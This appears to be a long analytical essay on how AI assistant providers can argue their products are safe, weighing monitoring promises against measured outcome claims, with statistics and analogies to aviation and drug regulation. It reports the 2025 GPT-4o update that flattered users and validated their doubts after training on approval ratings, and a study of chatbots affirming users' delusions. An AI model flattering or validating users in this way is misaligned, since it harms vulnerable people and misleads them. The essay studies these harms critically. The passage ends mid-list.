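An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model in April 2025 illustrates the challenge. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The checks it did run generally gave good results. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released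 it because of the positive signals from users.

One probable cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the A/B test also partly relied on. Because OpenAI used approval both to train the model and to test it, the test was unlikely to reveal that the model had become sycophantic. A long list of indicators can be weak in the same way if they all miss the same problem.

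### Collecting and analysing violations in time

A provider could support the next part of the argument by publishing how long its staff take to notice a violation, investigate it and find the cause. Inspectors would want to see the slowest times as well as the average, and the number of violations still waiting for analysis.

Ratiu and colleagues do not challenge the reliability of collection, because they consider it less uncertain than the rest. That is reasonable for a car, which can record each unexpected activation of a safety system, but less so for an assistant, because the provider usually depends on automatic classifiers to find violations. A classifier that recognised dependence in conversations with one model may fail when the next model writes in a different style. The provider would have to measure the classifier's accuracy again after each major release.

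Diffuse harms are hard to analyze. The analysis may take too long to prevent a loss, and staff may not identify the cause precisely enough to choose a remedy. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI initially assessed that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together may have tipped the model into sycophancy. Testing each change separately would not have exposed a combined effect.

OpenAI nevertheless recognised the problem quickly. It began the release on Thursday 24 April, completed it on Friday, and by Sunday had concluded from early usage, user feedback and other signals that the model was behaving badly. The detection lag, or the time from the start of a harm to its recognition, was about three days. Many people were still exposed, because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

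Three days is weak evidence of how long a less obvious harm would go unnoticed, because the assistant changed abruptly and many users could see that something was wrong. If a series of updates made it slightly more flattering each month, nobody would have a sudden change to complain about. OpenAI could also decide that the model was too sycophantic without knowing whether anyone had become ill.

### Responding effectively

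Ratiu and colleagues list possible responses for self-driving cars, from reducing speeds and limiting where the cars may drive, up to grounding the whole fleet. The company may also need to update the software, the safety case and the indicators. The equivalents for an AI assistant might be shortening sessions, switching off a memory feature, returning to an earlier model or withdrawing the assistant completely.

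Late that Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The response lag, from recognizing the problem to effectively correcting it, was therefore about two days, with some improvement sooner.

This is good evidence that OpenAI could reverse a bad update. It is weaker evidence that the company could fix a problem that had been present for a year, because there might be no earlier version without the problem. Staff would then have to design and test a new remedy.

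The corresponding challenge claims are that the response comes too late or does nothing, that restrictions on use are insufficient, and that the revised indicators are no better than the old ones. To answer them, a provider would need measurements from before and after past corrections, including corrections that failed. It would also need to check on the people already affected, because restoring an older model doesn't bring back the friends someone drifted away from during months of heavy use.

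OpenAI's promised changes included sycophancy tests before release and an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback. It also promised to block a launch because of proxy measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B results look good. This last commitment may matter most, because the people who decided on the April release already knew about the testers' doubts, and better monitoring alone would not have stopped it.

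### Checking the indicators

A company also has to check whether its indicators work. Ratiu and colleagues propose eight further monitors, which they call meta-indicators, as a starting point. In the table, high-level claims concern the safety of the whole system, and low-level claims concern its parts.

| What sets off the meta-indicator | What the company must have observed |
|---|---|
| A loss occurs without any low-level indicator having crossed its threshold | A loss |
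| A high-level indicator crosses its threshold without warning from low-level ones | A high-level violation |
| An indicator crosses its threshold again before staff have analysed the last violation | Repeated violations |
| Staff can't find a conclusive cause | A violation |
| Violations continue and the data offer no insight into why | Repeated violations |
| A remedy fails to prevent further violations | Repeated violations |
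| Revised low-level indicators still fail to predict high-level violations | Repeated high-level violations |
| Restrictions on use fail to prevent further violations | Repeated violations |

This works well for cars because crashes are hard to miss. If a car hits a cyclist without any warning from the company's safety indicators, the company knows that the indicators are inadequate and can improve them.

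An excess depressive episode can't be observed in that way. Suppose the hypothetical assistant causes its 50,000 extra episodes through a habit that no indicator covers. The provider records no loss, because it can't tell these episodes from the five million that would have happened anyway. No indicator crosses its threshold, so none of the eight meta-indicators goes off. The provider would see the same thing if the assistant were harmless, and could sincerely present the lack of alerts as evidence of good monitoring.

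For the check to be useful, the provider would have to detect losses at the level of groups, by comparing depression rates between users randomly assigned to the standard version and those assigned to a more cautious one. A higher rate with the standard version would count as a loss. If the low-level indicators had given no warning of it, the provider would know that those indicators fail to detect some losses.

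An easier test is to feed the current monitoring system conversations with a model known to behave badly, such as the withdrawn version of GPT-4o. If the system doesn't raise an alarm, it isn't sensitive enough. If it does, the provider knows the system can detect that kind of behaviour, but still doesn't know whether the behaviour makes people depressed.

### Updating a safety case during use

Monitoring can also change how much confidence a company should have in its safety case. A case that engineers revise with operating data is called a dynamic safety case. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) aims to use such revisions to reveal practical drift, in which operators gradually relax safeguards to improve performance. The operators don't notice that the risk has risen because no accident follows.

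Their illustration is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway with the help of a camera. If it can't see the markings, a safeguard should disengage the camera-based system. In 32 tests the safeguard works 24 times, or 75% of the time. Operators then relax it to get aircraft off the runway faster, and it fails four times in ten taxi operations. Adding the new results to the old gives

$$\frac{24 + 6}{32 + 10} \approx 0.714$$

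The same data suggest that the markings are obscured more often than the designers assumed. The two revisions together raise the estimated chance of running off the side of the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 taxi operations. The official risk category remains "low", so a manager who looked only at the category would see no change. When the operators also relax another safeguard, the estimate rises to about 24 per 100,000, which is above the approved level even if no aircraft has yet left the runway.

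A provider could drift in much the same way by delaying its break reminders, making the assistant's tone warmer and sending more notifications. Each change could be popular, and none might be followed by visible harm. But Denney and Pai can calculate how drift affects accidents because their model links each safeguard to the chance of leaving the runway. The provider has no such model for depression, so it could update its confidence that break reminders appear on time, but not its estimate of how many depressive episodes they prevent.

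Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, update confidence in individual claims instead. Subjective logic divides confidence into belief that a claim is true, disbelief and uncertainty. With $r$ favourable observations, $s$ unfavourable ones and a constant $W$, usually 2, the shares are

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+W}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+W}, \qquad u = \frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

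In this formula, $d$ stands for disbelief, not the excess chance of harm. Suppose a provider claims that its assistant encourages isolated users to contact other people. In tests before release, the assistant passes 90 checks and fails 8, so belief is 0.90, disbelief 0.08 and uncertainty 0.02. During the first week of use, it passes 7 checks and fails 3. Simply adding these results to the earlier ones would reduce belief only to 0.88, because there were far more checks before release.

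Herd and colleagues consider that reaction too mild for a warning about safety. Their method adds the new results and then moves a fraction of the belief to disbelief. That fraction is the disbelief that the new results alone would justify, here $3/(7+3+2)$, or 0.25. Belief falls to 0.66 and disbelief rises to 0.32. A perfect second week would bring belief back only to 0.69. These figures are not ordinary probabilities, because the method deliberately gives bad results too much weight, but managers could use them to set a clear rule for when to intervene.

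The method also counts an absence of violations as favorable evidence, which is dangerous if the indicator is faulty. With the same initial test results, passing ten checks a week for 100 weeks would raise belief to 0.99, even if the classifier behind the checks could not record a failure. Herd and colleagues avoided this problem by demonstrating the method on a simulated car that had to detect traffic cones. The simulator provided the position of every cone, so they could count the ones the car missed. They acknowledge that real use would depend on accurate data and carefully chosen thresholds, and that old evidence may need to be given less weight over time. For an assistant, accurate data would have to include some direct evidence about users.

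### Minimum evidence for a process-adequacy claim

A provider that wants regulators to take its claim seriously should be able to produce at least the following:

- Coverage: a list of plausible harms, the claims and indicators tied to each, and the harms that have no indicator. Outsiders should have had a chance to add to the list, and at least one indicator should measure how users are doing rather than what the assistant wrote.
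- Sensitivity: the smallest change that each indicator can reliably tell from chance, and the share of known bad cases that it misses. The provider should repeat these tests whenever it changes the model or the classifier.
- Lag: recorded times from the start of past problems to their recognition, and from recognition to effective correction. Gradual problems need separate figures, because a fast reaction to a bad update doesn't show that the provider would notice a slow decline.
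- Authority to act: a named person who can stop a release or withdraw a model without the consent of those responsible for growth, and a written record of each warning and the decision that followed. The provider should also state in advance which results would oblige that person to act.
- Tested response: results from drills and real corrections, with measurements before and after. These should show that the remedy worked, that it didn't create a different harm, and what the provider did for people whom the problem had already affected.

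## The objection that a process claim only postpones the safety argument

A process-adequacy claim is at its core a promise that the provider will notice harm and respond to it, which leaves open how much harm the assistant is doing now. A company can sincerely make that promise about a dangerous product as well as a harmless one, so the promise alone gives a regulator no reason to think the product is harmless.

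A process claim also shifts the burden of proof, which in a safety case normally lies with the developer. If reviewers accept a promise to respond, the product stays on sale until somebody shows that it does harm, and users are exposed to any harm in the meantime. At the assumed rate of 50,000 excess episodes a year, 150,000 would occur if the evidence took three years to arrive.

The provider might answer that its monitoring has run for a year without raising an alarm. The value of that record depends on how often the monitoring would miss real harm. Suppose a regulator starts out thinking it equally likely that the assistant is harmless or that it causes 500,000 excess episodes a year. Suppose also that the monitoring has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm about a harmless assistant, and an 80% chance of missing the harmful one. After a quiet year, the probability that the assistant is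 harmful is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.80}{0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.99} \approx 0.45$$

The regulator has learned very little. If the monitoring had only a 5% chance of missing the harm, the same year without a detection would lower the probability of harm to about 5%. The objection is therefore strongest against a provider that can't say how much its monitoring would miss.

### The gap between a good process and a safe product

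Safety engineers have argued for decades about a similar problem with software. Hardware parts wear out at rates that engineers can measure, but software fails because of design mistakes, which are much harder to count in advance. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) reports that testing before release can generally demonstrate a rate of between one failure in 1,000 hours and one in 10,000 hours. For software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophic accident in a civil aircraft, the target is one failure in a billion flying hours. The paper cites an estimate that testing to that standard would take 114,155 years.

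Many software standards therefore require evidence about the development process instead. The more dangerous a failure would be, the more rigorous the process a company must follow, and a company that has followed it claims to be confident enough in the result. A rigorous process may make a low failure rate more likely, but nobody has established by how much, a problem Habli and colleagues call an "inductive gap". DO-178B, a standard for aviation software, includes a warning against inferring a failure rate from the rigour of the process. John McDermid, a safety engineer at York, looked for evidence that stricter processes produce software that fails less often, and concluded that the assumption was at best questionable.

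To narrow the gap, Habli and colleagues propose an explicit argument about the product. Their example is a long-range air-to-air missile that must not launch prematurely. The designers use two differently built software components to prevent this. Each component can then have a higher failure rate than the overall target of 2 × 10⁻⁸, provided the two don't tend to fail together. The engineers can't prove a precise rate for either component, so they turn to evidence that gives them confidence in each one, such as test results and a mathematical analysis of its behaviour.

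Evidence about the process comes below that in the argument. The engineers show that the testers were competent and independent of the designers, that the test cases covered every safety requirement, and that the team ran them on the final code. Each fact about the process supports a particular test, and each test supports a claim about the missile.

An AI provider that wanted to connect its monitoring to a limit of 60,000 episodes would similarly have to show how the sensitivity and speed of that monitoring translate into a maximum number of extra episodes.

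The analogy slightly understates the value of monitoring. A coding standard does nothing once the software is running, whereas a provider that finds a recurring harmful behavior in its assistant can remove it. But the missile engineers could at least test the function they cared about, and a provider that checks only conversations has no comparable test for depression.

### Nimrod and the charge of confirmation bias

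On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had almost certainly touched a hot duct that the manufacturer had fitted decades earlier. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the official review, concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

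BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many of them with only a vague recommendation for further work. The hazard that destroyed the aircraft was among them. BAE gave its customer the impression that it had finished the task. The ministry's project team later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable", and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

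A note that a hazard needs further work is a deferral. The Nimrod safety case contained such deferrals even though it claimed that the aircraft itself was safe, so a company can't avoid the problem just by making an outcome claim. The people involved had warnings from fuel leaks on Nimrods in the 1970s and 1980s and from a hot-air duct that ruptured on another aircraft in the fleet in November 2004. Yet many of those working on the safety case assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. An AI provider that treated a few years without a scandal as proof of safety would make the same mistake.

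In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers that military safety cases had produced "paper safety". Auditors tended to check the process behind a safety case and neglect its substance. The writers set out to show that the equipment was safe and didn't ask why it might not be. He still considered safety cases invaluable, but wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" and agreed with two York engineers that the cases should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe".

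Although that wording sounds like a process-adequacy claim, the York engineers wanted each case to identify the hazards and their causes, assess the controls, and show where further action was needed to bring a risk down to an acceptable level. They would not have accepted a statement that good people are watching. The new name didn't last either. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them. People still make the underlying complaint. Nuclear Engineering International reports that a taskforce on British nuclear regulation wants safety cases to stop being "a paper exercise for regulatory approval".

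Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to the method of arguing for safety itself. In the slides for *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she contends that people can always produce evidence that something is safe, whether it is or not. Because of confirmation bias, those who set out to prove safety will look for favourable evidence and read ambiguous evidence favourably. She concludes that regulators should not certify a system on the basis of an argument for its safety.

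Some defenders of safety cases accept part of this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, call the worry about confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further, citing research that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of the bias. On a mailing list for safety engineers in 2014, Peter Ladkin asked why, if the bias is such a big problem, the people who certify civil aircraft don't suffer badly from it. His question is reasonable, but answering it would require research comparing methods, and Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found very little.

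Outcome claims are vulnerable to the same bias. To estimate excess depression, a provider's analysts have to choose a comparison group, a definition of an episode and a way to adjust for differences between users. A team told to show fewer than 60,000 episodes may well find a defensible combination that gives 55,000. Still, an outsider with access to the data can recalculate the estimate using other combinations, but can't check a promise to respond in this way.

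*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) proposes that engineers look for challenges at every step as they build the argument. A rebutting challenge is evidence that a claim is false, such as a sound study that finds 90,000 excess episodes. An undercutting challenge weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false, such as the discovery that the analysts changed their definition of an episode after seeing the results. A provider could pay an outside team to look for both.

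### Why outcome claims also need process evidence

The objection goes too far if it leads a regulator to ignore process evidence. Habli and colleagues consider such evidence essential to a safety case, because a test result is only as trustworthy as the people, tools and methods that produced it.

This matters especially when the effect is small. Suppose the hypothetical provider randomly assigns a million users to the assistant and another million to go without it for a year. At the assumed rates, the first group has 50,500 depressive episodes and the second has 50,000. The researchers rely on surveys, and everyone answers except 1% of the people in the first group who had an episode. The researchers therefore miss 505 cases and count 49,995 in the first group, five fewer than in the second. A regulator who saw only the two totals would conclude that the assistant was harmless. To judge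 the result, the regulator needs to know how the researchers followed up people who stopped responding.

An outcome claim also goes out of date when the provider replaces the model, so somebody has to watch for changes that would invalidate the estimate.

*MASSC Issue 3*, the British military's current manual for aircraft safety cases, gives process evidence a supporting role of this kind. The overall safety argument depends on risk management, compliance with safety regulation, and confidence in the processes and governance that deliver the evidence. In the manual's worked example, an operator must show both that its flying orders are suitable and that crews follow them.

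### Deferrals, conditional claims and backing claims

A provider that talks about its monitoring may be doing any of three things. It may be making a pure deferral, which puts off the safety argument and leaves present risk unaddressed. It may be making a conditional claim, that the product is safe enough for now, within stated limits and while stated checks hold. Or it may be making a backing claim, which gives reasons to trust some other piece of evidence. Here is how the provider of the hypothetical assistant might defend it on 1 January 2027:

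> We monitor conversations around the clock, work with leading clinicians, and will act promptly if evidence of a rise in depression emerges.

It could instead publish this:

> We randomly assigned adult users to the standard assistant or a more cautious version for six months. On that evidence, the standard assistant causes at most 200,000 more depressive episodes a year than the cautious one. This claim applies only to the current model. We will publish a larger trial by 30 September. If it shows more than 60,000 extra episodes a year, or if we miss the date, we will move everyone to the cautious version within 14 days.

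The round-the-clock statement is a pure deferral, and the statement built on a trial is a conditional claim. Five tests tell them apart.

One is whether the provider makes an interim claim about present risk. The promise of round-the-clock monitoring includes no such claim. The trial provides a figure of 200,000 excess episodes a year, so up to 150,000 could occur in the nine months before the deadline. A regulator then knows how much harm it could be permitting, and may well find that unacceptable and refuse permission.

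The provider should also specify in advance what evidence would trigger a correction. A commitment to act "if evidence emerges" lets it decide what counts as evidence later, when it already knows how expensive a correction would be. A numerical threshold, such as an excess of 60,000 a year, or 0.06 percentage points among 100 million users, is harder to reinterpret.

The conditional claim also sets a deadline. Without one, the provider could gather evidence indefinitely without breaking its commitment. Missing the deadline has the same consequence as a bad result, so the provider gains nothing by delaying a trial it expects to go badly.

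Committing to a specific response matters for similar reasons. A promise to "act promptly" could mean withdrawing the model or convening a working group. The cautious version, however, already exists, and an inspector can check whether users have it after 14 days.

Finally, it should be possible for evidence to refute the claim. If depression rose sharply, the provider could still say that it was monitoring conversations and would act once the evidence was clear. But a sound trial that found an excess of 250,000 a year would show that the interim figure was wrong. A result of 100,000 would be consistent with the interim figure but would still require the switch.

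A claim can pass all five tests and still be false or inadequate. If both versions of the assistant make people depressed, comparing them won't reveal the harm they share. The regulator would also need some way to hold the company to its 14-day promise, since the switch might cost the company a lot of money.

A backing claim for the same trial might be that the clinicians who assessed users didn't know which version each person had. This claim bears on how far to trust a result that already exists, so it isn't a deferral, even though it has no deadline, trigger or promised response. A reader can check it by asking which evidence it supports and whether that evidence concerns harm. The monitoring and the clinicians in the round-the-clock statement might also be good backing if the provider had an estimate of harm for them to support.

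### Accelerated drug approval

Drug regulators have long accepted some evidence after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug for a serious condition based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the benefit patients want. For a cancer drug, the surrogate might be tumour shrinkage and the benefit longer life. As ICER's *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026) explains, the surrogate must be reasonably likely to predict the benefit, and the manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial to verify the benefit.

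This is a conditional claim in outline, with an interim judgement based on evidence, a specified study to come, and the possibility of withdrawal. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*, which covers 1992 to 2025 and excludes vaccines and gene and cell therapies, found that later evidence had verified 60% of conditional approvals. Another 14% had ended in withdrawal, and confirmatory trials were still in progress for the remaining 26%. Nearly one in five of the approvals with a final outcome had therefore been withdrawn.

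Those figures don't give the share of trials that failed. Some approvals survive a failed trial, at least for a time, and regulators call these "dangling" indications. In Pink Sheet's *Pazdur On Accelerated Approval*, Richard Pazdur, director of the FDA's cancer centre, argued that a failed trial calls for nuanced judgement rather than automatic withdrawal, but conceded that the agency needed to explain such decisions better. Discretion can be medically justified, for instance if a trial was badly designed. But a company that knows its approval may survive a failed trial has made a weaker commitment than the one in the sample claim above.

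Some trials also run late. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, set out to estimate how many Americans might be taking drugs whose trials the FDA still listed as ongoing or delayed, even though the final reports were due before the end of 2025. The approval itself is one cause of delay. Friends of Cancer Research's *30 Years of Accelerated Approval* notes that recruitment can become difficult once patients can get a drug without joining a trial.

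An AI provider would have the same difficulty comparing users with people who had no assistant, because few people would agree to give theirs up for a year. Comparing two versions of the assistant would be much easier, since the provider decides which version each person receives.

The original decision can be weak as well. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, a review by the US health department's inspector general, examined 24 drugs and had concerns about three. The FDA had approved all three despite doubts among its reviewers or advisory committees. For two of them, it had considered analyses that weren't in the company's original plan. Two of the three are now off the market, and the third's confirmatory trial is late.

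Congress responded to such problems in December 2022. According to IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026), the FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before or shortly after approval, and can withdraw approval more quickly when a company fails to pursue its trial diligently. In June 2026 a cancer drug lost its approvals for a sarcoma and for follicular lymphoma after its confirmatory trial revealed a safety problem. Without that trial, the problem might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

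A regulator can also undermine a conditional route by not using it. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study of 385 cancer drug approvals from 2006 to 2025. The study found a growing number of approvals based on single-arm trials, which have no comparison group, and the researchers worried that the FDA was using accelerated approval too little. If a regulator treats weak evidence as final, the company has less reason to produce better evidence.

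Doctors can stop prescribing a drug when it fails a later trial, a safeguard that AI assistants lack. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, reports on research into cancer drugs that failed their confirmatory trials but stayed on the market for other uses. Doctors could still have prescribed them for the unproven use, but prescriptions fell soon after the bad results. Nobody prescribes an AI assistant, and most users would never hear about a disappointing trial, so the provider or the regulator would have to make the correction.

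Patients and users also get different things in return for accepting the uncertainty. Someone with a serious illness and few treatments left may reasonably accept a drug whose benefit is unproven. A person who uses an assistant to draft emails has much less reason to accept an unmeasured risk of depression, so a regulator could fairly demand more before a new model reaches everyone. For example, it could require the provider to have already assigned users to each version and recorded their baseline mental health.

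## Whether monitoring can detect a small rise in a common harm

A trial that compares two versions of an assistant can miss real harm if too few people take part. For a condition as common as depression, several hundred thousand people can be too few. This is a problem for both claims, because a provider that states a limit needs data precise enough to show that harm is below it, and one that promises to respond has to notice the harm first.

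### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose that an assistant raises the yearly rate of depressive episodes from 5.0% to 5.1%. That is twice the rise assumed so far, and among 100 million users it means 100,000 extra episodes a year. The provider compares two equal groups and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). It also wants no more than a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none (the 5% level). Each group then needs

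$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0475 + 0.0484)}{0.001^2} \approx 750{,}000$$

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula squares the difference between the rates, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Detecting the original rise of 0.05 percentage points would take about three million people in each group. The trial imagined earlier, with a million people in each group, would miss it almost two times in three even if everyone answered the survey.

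The same formula gives the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest change that a monitoring scheme can reliably tell from chance:

| People in each group | Smallest rise detectable with 80% power | Extra episodes a year among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 percentage points | 900,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.28 | 280,000 |
| 1 million | 0.087 | 87,000 |
| 10 million | 0.027 | 27,000 |
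| 50 million | 0.012 | 12,000 |

A finding of "no significant difference" means little without this number. If two groups of 10,000 had exactly the same rate of depression, the 95% confidence interval would still be consistent with about 600,000 extra episodes a year.

Large providers have enough users to detect quite small effects. But showing that harm is below a limit can take more people than detecting it. If the true excess is 50,000 and the claimed limit is 60,000, the trial has to distinguish rates only 0.01 percentage points apart. That would take about 59 million people in each group, which together is more users than the hypothetical assistant has. With a limit of 150,000, about 590,000 in each group would be enough.

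These figures assume perfect measurement. A trial this large would probably use a questionnaire instead of clinical interviews. Suppose the questionnaire correctly classifies 85% of people who had an episode and 85% of those who didn't. True rates of 5.0% and 5.1% would then be measured as 18.50% and 18.57%, and each group would need 4.8 million people instead of 750,000.

Monitoring several harms makes detection harder. A provider that tests for 20 harms at the 5% level will average one false alarm per round, even if the assistant causes none of them. It can lower the false-alarm rate for each test to 0.25%, but each test then needs nearly twice as many people to detect the same rise.

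### Randomisation, health records and staggered releases

A larger sample reduces only the errors due to chance. A rise from 5.0% to 5.1% is a relative increase of 2%. If one group were slightly lonelier or poorer than the other, that difference alone could create or hide a rise of this size, however many people took part.

Random assignment deals with this by making the groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences. The provider has to give some users a different version for months, follow them up and keep the two versions distinct. Users may also get around the assignment. If 30% of those given a more cautious version switch to a rival product that affects them as the standard version would, the measured difference shrinks by 30% and the trial needs about twice as many people. AI products also change a lot in a year. If the provider updates both versions during the trial, the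 trial compares two ways of running an assistant and can't show which update caused the harm.

With users' permission, researchers could link accounts to medical records. This would avoid relying on people to answer surveys, but it would give someone access to both private conversations and health data. Records also miss anyone who doesn't see a doctor. If only half of depressive episodes are recorded, the required sample doubles to about 1.5 million in each group. An assistant that encouraged depressed users to seek help would also appear to cause depression, because more of them would get a diagnosis.

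A staggered release gives the new version to some regions before others. This takes fairly little extra work, since providers often release updates gradually anyway, but it delays improvements for the regions that get the update later. The gap also has to be long enough for harm to appear. OpenAI took two days to roll out its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, which left no useful period for comparing people with and without it.

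Regions also differ in their underlying rates. If every region had 100,000 users and the same underlying rate, eight regions in each group would be enough to detect a 0.1-point rise. If the rates normally vary between regions with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the provider would need about 70 in each group. Comparing each region with its own past would reduce that number, if nothing else, such as the local economy, changed at the same time.

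### Why case reports miss a common harm

Drug regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports, which doctors and patients send in when they suspect that a drug caused an illness. If nobody suspects the drug, the illness goes unreported. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) lists common illnesses and delayed effects among the things that spontaneous reporting detects poorly.

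Most drug reactions go unreported. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises a review by Hazell and Shakir of 37 studies from 12 countries. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. For specific pairs of a drug and a serious reaction, the median was 85%.

Monitoring can miss most cases of even a dramatic illness. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel away, is usually a reaction to a drug. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 episodes over six years were reported to the national monitoring programme. Reporting can be much more complete, as at one Australian centre where staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions.

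The reviewed studies measured reporting of reactions that researchers could recognise as reactions, but no one can tell which depressive episodes are excess. The 6% reporting rate therefore does not imply that 50,000 excess episodes would produce 3,000 reports about the hypothetical assistant. If one in every thousand users who become depressed blamed the assistant, whatever the real cause, the provider would receive 5,050 reports a year. It would receive 5,000 if the assistant were harmless, and a single newspaper story could easily change the total by more than that difference of 50.

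### Rofecoxib

Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common and have many other causes. Regulators in the United States and Europe approved it in 1999. By June 2000 the FDA had the results of VIGOR, a Merck trial in which 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on an older painkiller, naproxen. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, the trial had 8,076 patients, which was more than enough because the formula above requires only about 2,900 in each group to detect a difference this large.

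The VIGOR trial detected the difference, but it had no placebo group, and the investigators misread the result, suggesting that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. In February 2001 the FDA prepared two reports on possible cardiovascular effects. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* recounts that scientists urged the agency to request more safety trials, but the agency asked only for precautions on the label. Warnings about heart attacks and strokes were added to the label in April 2002. In September 2004 the placebo-controlled APPROVe trial found a higher risk of both after 18 months of treatment, and Merck withdrew the drug.

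*Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) examines when other data could have revealed rofecoxib's heart attack risk. In the World Health Organization's database of spontaneous reports, the first heart attack attributed to the drug appeared in late 2003. The reports crossed the usual warning threshold in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug had been withdrawn. Of the 2,422 heart attacks eventually reported, 93% had happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them only after the risk became public, so by then the number of reports reflected publicity more than current harm.

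Health records from four European countries, covering 30 million people, showed the problem much earlier. By the third quarter of 2000, heart attacks were 4.5 times as common among patients taking rofecoxib as among those not taking it. Patadia and colleagues caution that their method didn't adjust for other differences between the two groups, and that researchers might have had to wait six months to a year for the data. Even so, researchers could have used the records to raise a warning by 2001.

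Moslemzadeh and colleagues analysed British general practice records in two ways. When they compared patients who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar patients who hadn't, current use of rofecoxib was associated with an 18% higher risk. When they compared each affected patient's use just before the event with that patient's own earlier use, the risk was 83% higher. The second method could have detected the harm after rofecoxib had been on the market for two years, and the first after three.

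Either estimate for rofecoxib would have justified an investigation. But two reasonable analyses of the same records differed by 65 percentage points, and an error a tenth that size would hide a 2% rise in depression. Comparing each patient with their own past, which gave the faster warning, works best for sudden illnesses and temporary exposures. It would be much less suitable for someone who uses an assistant every day and slowly becomes depressed.

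The total harm from rofecoxib is still uncertain. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites an estimate of up to 120,000 cardiovascular events in the United States, 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives about 100,000 American heart attacks and 10,000 deaths. Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a possible 1.3 million extra events worldwide, which comes from multiplying the 16 extra events per 1,000 patients in the APPROVe trial by more than 80 million users. That figure is probably too high, because many people took the drug only briefly, and their analysis found a higher risk only after three months of continuous use.

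### What reports and incident counts show about AI

Nobody has a comparable set of health records for chatbot users, so researchers have started with individual accounts. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* covers 185 accounts submitted through the website of the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. Affected people wrote 95, and relatives, partners and others wrote the rest. Four accounts described a suicide, and clinicians judged that 102 described delusional beliefs. They also judged that the chatbot had validated those beliefs in 50 of the 102.

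Researchers can use accounts like these to learn what to look for, such as long use (a median of 12 months) and chatbots that confirm a delusion, but not to estimate how often such harm happens. The study also has no comparison group of people who used chatbots in the same way and stayed well. Isolation featured in 57% of accounts, for example, but companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot, so some of these people were probably isolated before they started.

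The dates are also hard to interpret. In most of the 86 accounts that give a start date, the harm began between April and September 2025. The sycophantic GPT-4o update came out in April, as did a feature that let ChatGPT remember earlier conversations. However, according to the study, the cluster may simply reflect growing use of chatbots.

Growing use is one of the problems that Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) set out to solve in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. The number of recorded incidents can rise because people report more of them, because more people use AI, or because each use has become more dangerous. Drug safety monitoring has the same difficulty. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, reports to the FDA of serious drug reactions rose four times faster than prescriptions between 1998 and 2005. The count alone can't show whether drugs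 became more dangerous or doctors became more willing to report reactions.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate harm and exposure separately and compare how fast each is growing. They sort the evidence for each estimate into four tiers:

1. Direct measurement from an authoritative source.
2. A combination of partial sources and proxy measures.
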